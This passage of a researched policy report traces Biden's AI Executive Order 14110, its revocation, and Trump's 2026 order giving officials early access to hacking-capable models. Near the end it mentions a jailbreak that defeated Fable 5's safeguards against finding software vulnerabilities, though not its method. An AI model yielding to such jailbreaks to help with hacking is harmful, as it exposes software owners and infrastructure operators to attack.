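- The chief AI officer could waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.
- OMB could give the agency up to another year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time.

Agencies had to report waivers to OMB and, where the law allowed, publish a summary of each one with its justification. This made waivers harder to abuse, though the officer granting them worked for the agency that wanted to use the AI. The phrase "principal basis" may have been a bigger loophole, because an agency could argue that a caseworker made the decision and only consulted the model's output, even if the caseworker almost always followed it.

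How well agencies complied is uncertain. In December 2024 they listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and classed 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. GAO rated this task as fully implemented after checking that M-24-10 contained the nine elements the order required, months before the deadline for agencies to apply the practices. That deadline passed only 50 days before Biden left office, which left little time to audit the results. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* summarises a January 2025 study that found significant progress in appointing AI leaders but called for more consistent compliance across agencies.

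### Buying AI and hiring specialists

In its second memorandum, M-24-18, OMB told agencies buying AI to share information about their purchases, encourage competition among suppliers, and get what they needed from suppliers to manage risks to rights and safety. For instance, a supplier might have to provide test results or agree not to train its models on non-public government data without permission. Because the government is a large customer, these terms could influence companies that no AI regulation covered. But the main contract requirements applied only to purchases that agencies opened for bids on or after 23 March 2025, two months after Biden left office.

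The order's hiring tasks mostly gave agencies better ways to recruit. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, let agencies hire AI specialists directly, without the usual ranking of applicants, and recruited data scientists for several agencies at once. The White House told GAO it expected at least 100 new AI staff by summer 2024, and in July it claimed more than 200. Not all were engineers, as the government was also recruiting lawyers, economists, project managers and recruiters for "AI and AI-enabling" roles. Biden set no hiring target, so agencies could complete these tasks without making a set number of hires.

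### How a grant condition reaches DNA suppliers

Companies sell synthetic DNA to laboratories that send them a sequence over the internet. Biden's order addressed the danger that someone could use AI to help design a harmful sequence and then buy the DNA. No federal law required suppliers to check what they were making, so the order relied on a condition in federal research grants.

The White House science office published its screening framework on 29 April 2024. A supplier that followed it would compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that customers ordering them had a legitimate reason. It would also report suspicious orders, keep records, protect its data and state publicly that it followed the framework. At first the supplier would screen stretches of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and from October 2026 stretches of 50, so that a buyer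 could not avoid detection by ordering a dangerous gene in short pieces.

The framework was voluntary for suppliers, but the grant condition gave them a reason to follow it. A university with a federal grant would have to buy genes from a supplier that had declared its compliance, or it could lose the grant. A supplier that refused to make the declaration would lose the university's business.

The condition could also affect purchases made without federal money, because a supplier that has already paid for screening software and trained staff has little reason to screen only some of its orders. Many large suppliers had been screening voluntarily through an industry consortium since 2009, so the condition would mainly have put pressure on the rest.

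A buyer without a federal grant could still go to a DNA supplier that did not screen, and someone planning an attack would have good reason to do so. The funding condition also relied on suppliers' own declarations. DHS had until 26 October 2024 to develop a way of testing whether their screening worked, but Stanford HAI's tracker, last updated that June, records no progress.

Agencies had to establish the condition by the same October deadline, but the framework gave grant recipients until 26 April 2025 to comply. Trump revoked the order 96 days before that date, so the requirement never applied to a purchase while the order was in force.

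### Open-weight models and the research pilot

The Commerce Department had to advise the President on models whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot recall such a model once people have copied it. The department delivered its report in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set indicators and be ready to act.

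The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a research computing program, with 10 other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, including several technology companies that donated resources. The White House reported that more than 80 research teams had received access by July 2024. A federal task force had estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Biden could start the pilot with existing funds and donations, but the full version required funding from Congress.

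### Which kinds of task were finished

Agencies did best on tasks they could complete with their own staff, money and legal powers. They wrote reports, set up councils and issued guidance, usually on time. M-24-10 bound only the government, but it went furthest because it required agencies to change how they used AI and its main deadline fell before Biden left office.

Measures aimed at people outside government took longer. The Commerce Department's two reporting rules remained proposals, the infrastructure guidelines stayed voluntary, and the conditions for DNA purchases and AI contracts were due to start in March and April 2025. For almost all of these measures, the order's deadlines only required agencies to publish a proposal or a framework, so agencies could meet them without changing anyone's behaviour.

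An agency could complete a binding regulation within Biden's term if it started early enough, as DHS did with a visa rule. The order directed DHS to continue modernising the H-1B programme, which admits skilled foreign workers, including AI specialists. DHS had published its proposed rule on 23 October 2023, a week before Biden signed the order. It issued the final rule in December 2024, and the rule took effect on 17 January 2025, almost 15 months after the proposal and three days before Biden left office. BIS did not propose its reporting rule for AI developers until four months before the end of his term.

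## How was the order revoked, and what ended with it?

President Trump ended Order 14110 on his first day back in office with one line in a list of 78 revocations. That cancelled Biden's instructions, but not the documents, programmes and agreements that agencies had already produced in response. Trump's officials had to deal with those separately, and they kept more of them than his campaign had suggested.

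### The promise to repeal it

Trump began saying that he would "cancel" the order soon after Biden signed it. The promise became party policy in the Republican platform, which a party committee approved on 8 July 2024 and convention delegates adopted on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. In a short passage, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal the "dangerous" order, which it said "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The platform did not identify these ideas or name any provision of the order.

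The order's opponents in business were more specific. Carl Szabo of NetChoice told TIME that Biden was making officials create "new, complex burdens on small businesses" instead of enforcing existing rules, and that this could hand America's lead to China. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, objected to regulating "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the order's computing thresholds. Fortune (2024) reported that his business partner Marc Andreessen feared the United States would hold itself back while China went ahead. The two men discussed the subject with Trump over dinner. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, worried that premature regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents".

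The complaint about small businesses doesn't apply to the reporting duty, which BIS expected to reach at most 15 well-resourced companies. Vance's worry doesn't apply well either, since the duty fell on the incumbents and not their smaller rivals. Both objections make more sense as fears about what regulators might do next.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he added that the order had politicised AI and derailed bipartisan progress towards legislation.

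Congress had not been close to passing a general AI law, so it is hard to show that the order derailed legislation. Thierer's argument about politicisation is stronger. Trump's AI orders of 2019 and 2020 had carried over into the Biden administration, so federal AI policy had already survived one change of party. Even in July 2024, Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade association, saw "a lot of similarity" between the two administrations' approaches.

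Republican voters did not obviously want less caution. In a poll that the AI Policy Institute shared with TIME that summer, 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But the question did not mention the order, and a voter could favor caution without supporting Biden's approach to it.

### Two executive orders and a letter

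After his inauguration on 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), on stage at a rally. It revoked a list of measures lettered (a) to (zzz). Order 14110 is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

Trump gave no reason specific to AI. In the opening section of his revoking order, he criticised diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". The words "artificial intelligence" appear only where the text gives the title of the revoked order. Engadget's *Trump executive order rescinds Biden's AI framework* noted that the text did not explain why any of the listed orders were chosen. The law did not require Trump to explain, because the duty to justify a repeal falls on agencies, not the President.

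Section 3(b) of Order 14148 shows that Trump's lawyers did not expect the revocation to undo the agencies' work. It required two White House officials to review everything the government had done under the 78 measures and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". Section 3(c) ordered a separate review of Biden's national security memoranda, including the October 2024 memorandum on AI. That memorandum was not on the list of revocations, so it stayed in force for the time being.

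Trump dealt with AI directly three days later, in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its text in the Federal Register (2025) calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and makes it US policy to sustain "global AI dominance". The opening claims that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies", but its working sections revoke nothing. They set up a review:

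1. The President's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser were to examine every action taken under Order 14110.
2. With the agencies, they were to identify actions that conflicted with the new policy or might obstruct it.
3. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
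4. Where an agency could not finish this at once, it was to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed.

The phrase "consistent with applicable law" meant that an agency had to go through the repeal procedure to remove a final rule. The exemptions could relieve companies in the meantime. Trump set no date for finishing the review and did not require anyone to publish the results, so outsiders have had to work out its effects product by product. He did give OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda on AI and his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

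The last formal step came on 17 March, 56 days after the revocation, when Trump reported it to Congress in a letter to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. The emergency statutes require Presidents to keep Congress informed, and Biden had relied on IEEPA for the cloud-computing provisions, amending Obama's 2015 order that declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Trump wrote that the emergency itself "remains in effect", so he kept the emergency powers on which a rule for cloud providers would depend.

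### Why the agencies' work did not disappear

An executive order directs officials to act, but what they produce usually gets its legal force from another source. A final rule depends on a statute, a grant condition on the terms of the grant, and a testing agreement on the consent of the parties. Voluntary guidance has no legal force. Revoking the order withdraws the instruction to officials, but it does not remove the legal basis for the rules, grant conditions and agreements that resulted.

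Defense One (2024) listed a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI used in health programmes as one of the order's results. The health department had proposed that rule under the Affordable Care Act in 2022, before the order was issued. The rule continued to bind hospitals and insurers after 20 January 2025. The H-1B visa rule, which had taken effect on 17 January, also stayed in force.

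The revocation ended everything that depended only on the order. This included the White House AI Council, which had no other legal basis, and deadlines that had not yet passed, such as those for labelling the government's digital content and setting up the last research institutes. The Homeland Security Department's AI Safety and Security Board ended at the same time for a separate reason, when the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees.

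| Product | Position on 20 January 2025 | What happened | What best explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI developers | Already conducted | Nothing to undo | Completed work |
| Reporting rule for developers | Proposed | Never became binding | The new administration did not want it |
| Rule for cloud providers | Proposed | Never became binding | No one finished it, though its main legal basis survived |
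| M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | In force | OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 | Statutory mandate, and agreement on much of the content |
| M-24-18, on buying AI | In force, with its main contract terms still to start | OMB replaced it with M-25-22 on 3 April 2025 | The same |
| AI Safety Institute | Office within NIST | Commerce renamed it CAISI on 3 June 2025 | Company consent, and a fit with the new policy |
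| NIST AI 600-1 and SP 800-218A | Final, voluntary | Stayed available | Completed work |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft | No final version known | Unfinished work with no mandate |
| DNA screening framework | Published, with the grant condition still to start | Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025 | Agreement on the aim but not on the text |
| Research computing pilot | Running | Continued | Existing budget, donations and agreement |

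### The survey and the two proposed rules

Companies had answered the January 2024 survey a year before the revocation, and Trump's order did not tell BIS to return or destroy their answers. The answers stayed confidential because the confidentiality rule is in the DPA. But they were losing value, because by 2025 a training plan from January 2024 would mostly have described models that were already on sale. The survey was also probably a pilot, since BIS had described an earlier 2024 survey that way, according to Capital Brief.

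The revocation did not by itself prevent BIS from finishing the reporting rule. The draft, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), cites three sources of authority: the DPA, Obama's 2012 order delegating powers under it, and Order 14110. Trump revoked only the third. The draft also defines a dual-use foundation model in full, so its meaning did not depend on the revoked order. New officials who wanted the reports could have deleted the citation to Order 14110, updated the reasoning and finished the rule.

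For a while the reporting rule seemed to be going ahead. Federal agencies publish an agenda of planned regulations twice a year, and the rule appeared in the spring 2025 edition, which Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* describes as the Trump administration's first. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, published in September 2025, more than seven months after Trump revoked the order, lists the rule at the "Final Rule Stage".

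Nobody seems to have been working on it, and it probably stayed on the list because nobody had removed it. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three BIS rules, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones, as the most important. The same statement describes the department's consultation practices as consistent with Executive Order 14094, which Trump had revoked in the same list of revocations as Order 14110, so old text evidently survives in these documents by oversight.

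The reporting rule does not appear in a list by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg of Commerce rules that were pending, completed or withdrawn in 2026. The firm lists only rules that affect international trade, so the omission proves little. BIS may never have formally withdrawn the proposal, though this makes no practical difference to companies.

A final reporting rule would have been harder to remove, but it might not have offered much more protection. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, and BIS stopped enforcing it. Formal repeal was still on the Commerce Department's agenda for fiscal year 2026. BIS could have treated a final reporting rule the same way, leaving the requirement in place without enforcing it.

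The rule for cloud providers had the stronger legal position. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule carried out Trump's order of January 2021 as well as parts of Biden's. Trump did not revoke his 2021 order, and the cyber emergency continued, so the rule lost only the instruction behind its reports on foreign customers' AI training.

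Even so, the rule had not become final when AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* copied its text in March 2025, and no final version is known. The spring 2025 agenda includes a proposal on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", but it belongs to a programme on technology from foreign adversaries, not on the identity of cloud customers. The cloud rule had a statute, an emergency and a presidential order behind it, but it stalled because none of them required the department to finish it.

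### Why OMB had to replace its memoranda

In Order 14179, Trump told OMB to "revise" M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary". Telling it to scrap them would not have made sense, because two statutes require OMB to issue guidance on AI regardless of who is President.

Trump signed the first of these, the AI in Government Act of 2020, as part of a spending law that December. It requires the director of OMB to issue a memorandum on how agencies acquire and use AI, including how to remove barriers to its use and reduce discriminatory bias. The director must update the memorandum every two years for ten years. Biden signed the second, the Advancing American AI Act, in December 2022 as part of the annual defence law. It requires OMB to ensure that contracts for AI deal with privacy, civil rights and the security of government data. It also requires agencies, for five years, to keep inventories of their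 uses of AI.

These statutes required some guidance, but not most of what it contained. Neither requires a chief AI officer in every agency or detailed safeguards for high-risk uses. They also do not guarantee prompt action, since OMB issued the first memorandum two and a half years late. The new administration could have met its legal duty with a much less detailed document.

OMB issued the replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. The main changes in the guidance on using AI were as follows:

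| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Promote AI and manage its risks | Kept, with more emphasis on removing barriers |
| Governance boards, a council of AI officers, public inventories | Required | Kept |
| Uses that need extra safeguards | Two categories, affecting rights or safety | One "high-impact" category |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight | Required for those uses | Kept |
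| Checking for unlawful discrimination, and notifying people whom a decision harms | Separate requirements | Dropped as separate requirements |
| Waivers | Reported to OMB and summarised publicly | Kept |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who will no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that although the administration claimed the memoranda "fundamentally shift" the government's direction, much of the guidance resembled what came before. The law firm Perkins Coie likewise found that the new memoranda formally rescinded the old ones but preserved much of their "foundational architecture". According to Brookings, at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024. The new memorandum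 gave any agency still without one 60 days to name one.

The lawyers' reading is more accurate than the White House's, since most of the safeguards remained. An agency still has to stop using a system that fails to comply, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Agencies also had new duties to write a policy on generative AI and assess their progress in adopting AI, though JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that some requirements apply only to the 24 largest departments and agencies.

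There were losses, though. People can still appeal when an agency refuses them a benefit, but an appeal is less useful if they don't know that AI was involved. Resetting the deadline also gave agencies another 16 months to apply safeguards that should have been in place since December 2024. ML Strategies (2025), a lobbying and consulting firm, lists the officers' changed duties among the five main changes. An official whose job is to speed up adoption may be more willing to grant waivers.

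The procurement contract terms in M-24-18 were due to start on 23 March 2025, so they seem to have applied for only 11 days before OMB replaced them. Perkins Coie points out that both administrations' versions share a weakness, because the government would eventually have to change its general purchasing regulations to bind contractors.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST. Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that the centre would not use it that way.

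Much of the work continued. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test models for demonstrable risks, particularly in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons, subjects on which the institute had already been testing models or preparing guidance. Lutnick gave CAISI the new tasks of assessing foreign AI systems, including checking them for backdoors, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

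The institute could outlast the order because the order had not created it, and NIST has statutory authority to develop standards and measurements for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic kept cooperating after the change of President. Cooperating gave them free expert testing and kept them on good terms with the government. Trump's officials also wanted to know how AI could help hackers and weapon-makers, which made the testing easy to defend as national security.

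The institute survived, but no statute then required the department to keep it open. The secretary had changed its name and purpose by announcement and could probably have closed it the same way. It still existed in 2026, when Trump issued his own order on frontier models.

NIST's two finished guidance documents for developers stayed available and remained voluntary. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, on which the Generative AI Profile is based.

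NIST is not known to have published a final version of its misuse guidelines, AI 800-1, after comments on the second draft closed in March 2025. Developers can still read the draft, which contains the most detailed federal advice on testing for dangerous abilities, but it apparently never became official guidance.

### DNA screening and research computing

The revocation came three months before a federal framework was due to start requiring federal grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

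Trump's order kept Biden's method, telling agencies that fund life-science research to make sure recipients bought from suppliers following the new version of the framework. It was stricter on paper because it called for screening that officials could verify, which the 2024 framework had lacked. But the science office missed its 3 August deadline, so laboratories and suppliers knew the old standard would be replaced without knowing what the new one would be. Although both Presidents wanted screening, the delay arose because no statute set a standard to apply in the meantime.

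The revocation had little effect on the National AI Research Resource pilot, which was already running on existing funds and donations and so no longer needed a presidential instruction. The administration also wanted more American AI research, and the AI Action Plan called for building up the programme. Later in 2025 the National Science Foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre. The programme still needed Congress to pay for the full version.

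### A burden lifted or a view lost?

When the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, it placed almost no burden on AI developers, although supporters of the revocation saw it as removing a burden on innovation. Developers had answered one survey, and even the proposed rule would have meant little paperwork for companies of their size. Most of the order's other requirements applied to the government itself, and OMB later kept many of them.

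The better argument for revocation is that the reporting requirement might have expanded. BIS had left itself free to add questions, and it could have lowered the computing threshold to cover smaller companies. Investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz expected reporting to lead to heavier regulation, and a company deciding where to invest might reasonably take that into account. Still, Congress would have had to pass a new statute before the government could require a licence to train a model.

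Much of the agencies' work survived the revocation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had told TIME before the election that scrapping the order would "feel like going back to ground zero". This was too pessimistic about the order as a whole but more accurate about the reporting duty, which had been the federal government's only compulsory means of learning what leading developers were training and what their safety tests had found.

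Voluntary arrangements covered part of the gap. Most leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety information with governments, so TIME suggested that repeal might have no immediate effect on national security. But a company can interpret such a promise narrowly or abandon it, and by January 2025 the AI Safety Institute had announced testing agreements with only OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI had no such agreement and was about to release Grok-3, the first known model above the order's general threshold according to Epoch AI's estimates.

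The government had only the answers to the 2024 survey about such training runs, so Trump's revocation did not end any ongoing monitoring. If BIS had finalised the rule just before Biden left office, the first quarterly notifications would have been due on 15 April 2025. Regular reports would have begun just as developers were starting to train models above the threshold and publishing less about how they did it.

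On balance, the government lost more from the revocation than the companies gained, but it kept the power to demand information from them. Order 14148 expressly preserved agencies' statutory authority, and Obama's delegation to the Commerce Department of the Defense Production Act power to collect information remained in force. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have sent AI developers a new compulsory survey the day after he took office, without a new law or executive order.

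## What did President Trump's 2026 order on frontier models restore, and what did it leave out?

In June 2026, less than 17 months after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which again asked AI developers to deal with the government before releasing their most capable models. Unlike Biden's order, it offers officials the chance to use a model before its release. But participation is voluntary for developers, and the order's tests cover only hacking.

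### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes as far outpacing humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Who gets such a model first matters a great deal, because criminals could use it to break into a bank that has not yet used it to find and repair flaws in its software. OpenAI announced a similar system, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Mondaq's legal analysis, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, credits the two models with reshaping the administration's approach to AI.

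On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on a planned order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information, said Trump could sign it as early as 21 May. He called off the signing that day, after the White House had already invited top AI executives. Reports attributed the cancellation to objections from several people, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, but that account is disputed.

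Reports also differ on how strict the drafts were. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early draft that was reportedly mandatory, but the version described to companies in May was voluntary. Both reports could be right, because the administration changed its approach several times. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the May draft "nearly identical" to the order Trump signed on 2 June.

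The main change from the draft was that the final order cut the maximum time the government could have with a model from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could fit 30 days around their other preparations without delaying a release. He also wrote that the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not every new version. The order's text contains no such limit, so its reach depends on where officials set the threshold.

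### What the order provides

The part that concerns developers is section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
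2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
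4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as utilities strengthen their defences early.

Under the order, a company could give officials access to its model up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. If partners were due to get the model on 1 September, officials could have it from 2 August. The public release might come much later. The order does not specify what officials should do with the model during this early access, or give them any power to postpone the release if they find something alarming.

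Testing for capability avoids some of the faults of the 2023 computing threshold, since a small model that is very good at hacking would qualify. But officials cannot use the 2026 process to learn about training runs that a company is only planning.

Keeping the benchmark classified stops developers from training their models on its questions and stops foreign governments from using it as a guide to what the NSA considers dangerous. But it also means that a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, and outside researchers can't check whether the tests measure the right things.

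The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the process. The Commerce Department, which was central to the 2023 order, has only a consulting role, through NIST. Most of the other sections concern defence against hackers. For example, the Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

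Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to powers claimed under section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. The clause also doesn't mention reporting, so the Commerce Department keeps its power to survey developers under the Defense Production Act.

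### The two orders side by side

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, including planned runs (10^23 for biological models) | Performance on a classified test of hacking ability |
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
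| Risks covered | Biological weapons, hacking, influence on real or virtual events, self-replication | Hacking |
| Computing clusters | Covered | Not covered |
| Main agency | Commerce Department, through BIS | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered |
| Sanction | Under the DPA, a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison | None |
| Publicity | Thresholds and draft rule published, companies' answers confidential | Benchmark classified, framework unpublished |

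One advantage of access over a report is that the NSA can run tests the company never thought of, while Biden's officials would have read about the tests a company chose to run, as the company described them. The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also involved this kind of access, but under agreements with the companies rather than a presidential order.

The 2026 order is less demanding than Order 14110 in most other respects. A company that expects an unwelcome result can decline to take part, and the government learns nothing about who holds a model's weights or how well the company protects them. The order focuses narrowly on hacking because Mythos had made that danger concrete, so a model that helped someone make a pathogen would not qualify as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking.

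AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* notes that Biden's order applied mainly to the government. Trump's order applies only to the government, because every duty in it falls on a federal official.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving Fable or Mythos to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

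US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, because it could not quickly separate its American users from the rest.

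Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain its product. According to the analysis, treating a model as a controlled item is novel, and so is treating access to a model as an export. No court is known to have ruled on either point.

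The letter gave a legal reason but no facts. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards keeping Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in iTnews, the company said the method had revealed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

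Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also shown that jailbreaks were not unusual. But the same weakness is more dangerous in a model that can write working attacks than in one that struggles with beginners' exercises. The government did not publish its evidence, so it is hard to judge how serious this jailbreak was.

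On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome of the dispute as a "fragile truce".

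Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known method and shows little about undiscovered ones. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* also reports Anthropic's claim that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency ban on Fable 5 looks weaker.

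Critics called the letter a departure from the process Trump had just announced. The order set few formal rules that the letter could have broken, because agencies had until August to design the framework and section 3(c) did not limit export controls. But the criticism is fair in substance, because the order had promised cooperation and ten days later a company needed the government's permission to serve foreign customers. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. The claim comes from one anonymous source with an interest in the matter, but if it is true, early access did not protect the company from a later ban.

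OpenAI was also affected. It showed its GPT-5.6 models to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports this request alongside the end of the Anthropic controls. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while the framework was being built. The arrangement was close to the process described in section 3, but OpenAI accepted it two weeks after Lutnick's letter had shown how the government could restrict a company by other means.

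### CAISI loses its public role

The government had voluntary testing agreements before Trump signed his order. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic (AI Law Wiki, 2026). CAISI can still test for the biological and chemical risks that the order omits.

The order does not name CAISI. It gives the NSA the decision on covered models and mentions NIST, CAISI's parent body, only among those to be consulted. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. The article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

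CAISI evidently kept working, since it tested Anthropic's safeguards in June. But outsiders lost the kind of detailed report that its predecessor had published on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Moving the work towards the NSA brings in more hacking expertise and secret information that a standards body may lack, but it also makes publication much less likely.

### A framework that only participants can read

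According to the White House, agencies finished the framework on time. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an unnamed official saying it was "complete by the deadline", and *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reports the same confirmation but no details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the finished text with companies, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported the same day that the White House did not plan to publish it.

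The framework's contents are known only from people briefed at those meetings. Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites them as saying that a covered model must be closed-source, meaning that the developer does not release the weights. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

The order leaves out open models, which is a large gap. A check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot recall it once it is released. The 30-day process suits closed models better, since only their developers can give a few trusted partners access and keep everyone else out. Officials would therefore find open models awkward to include, but an open model as good at hacking as Mythos would be at least as dangerous.

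In September, companies still did not know how to start the process or who in the government would see their models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

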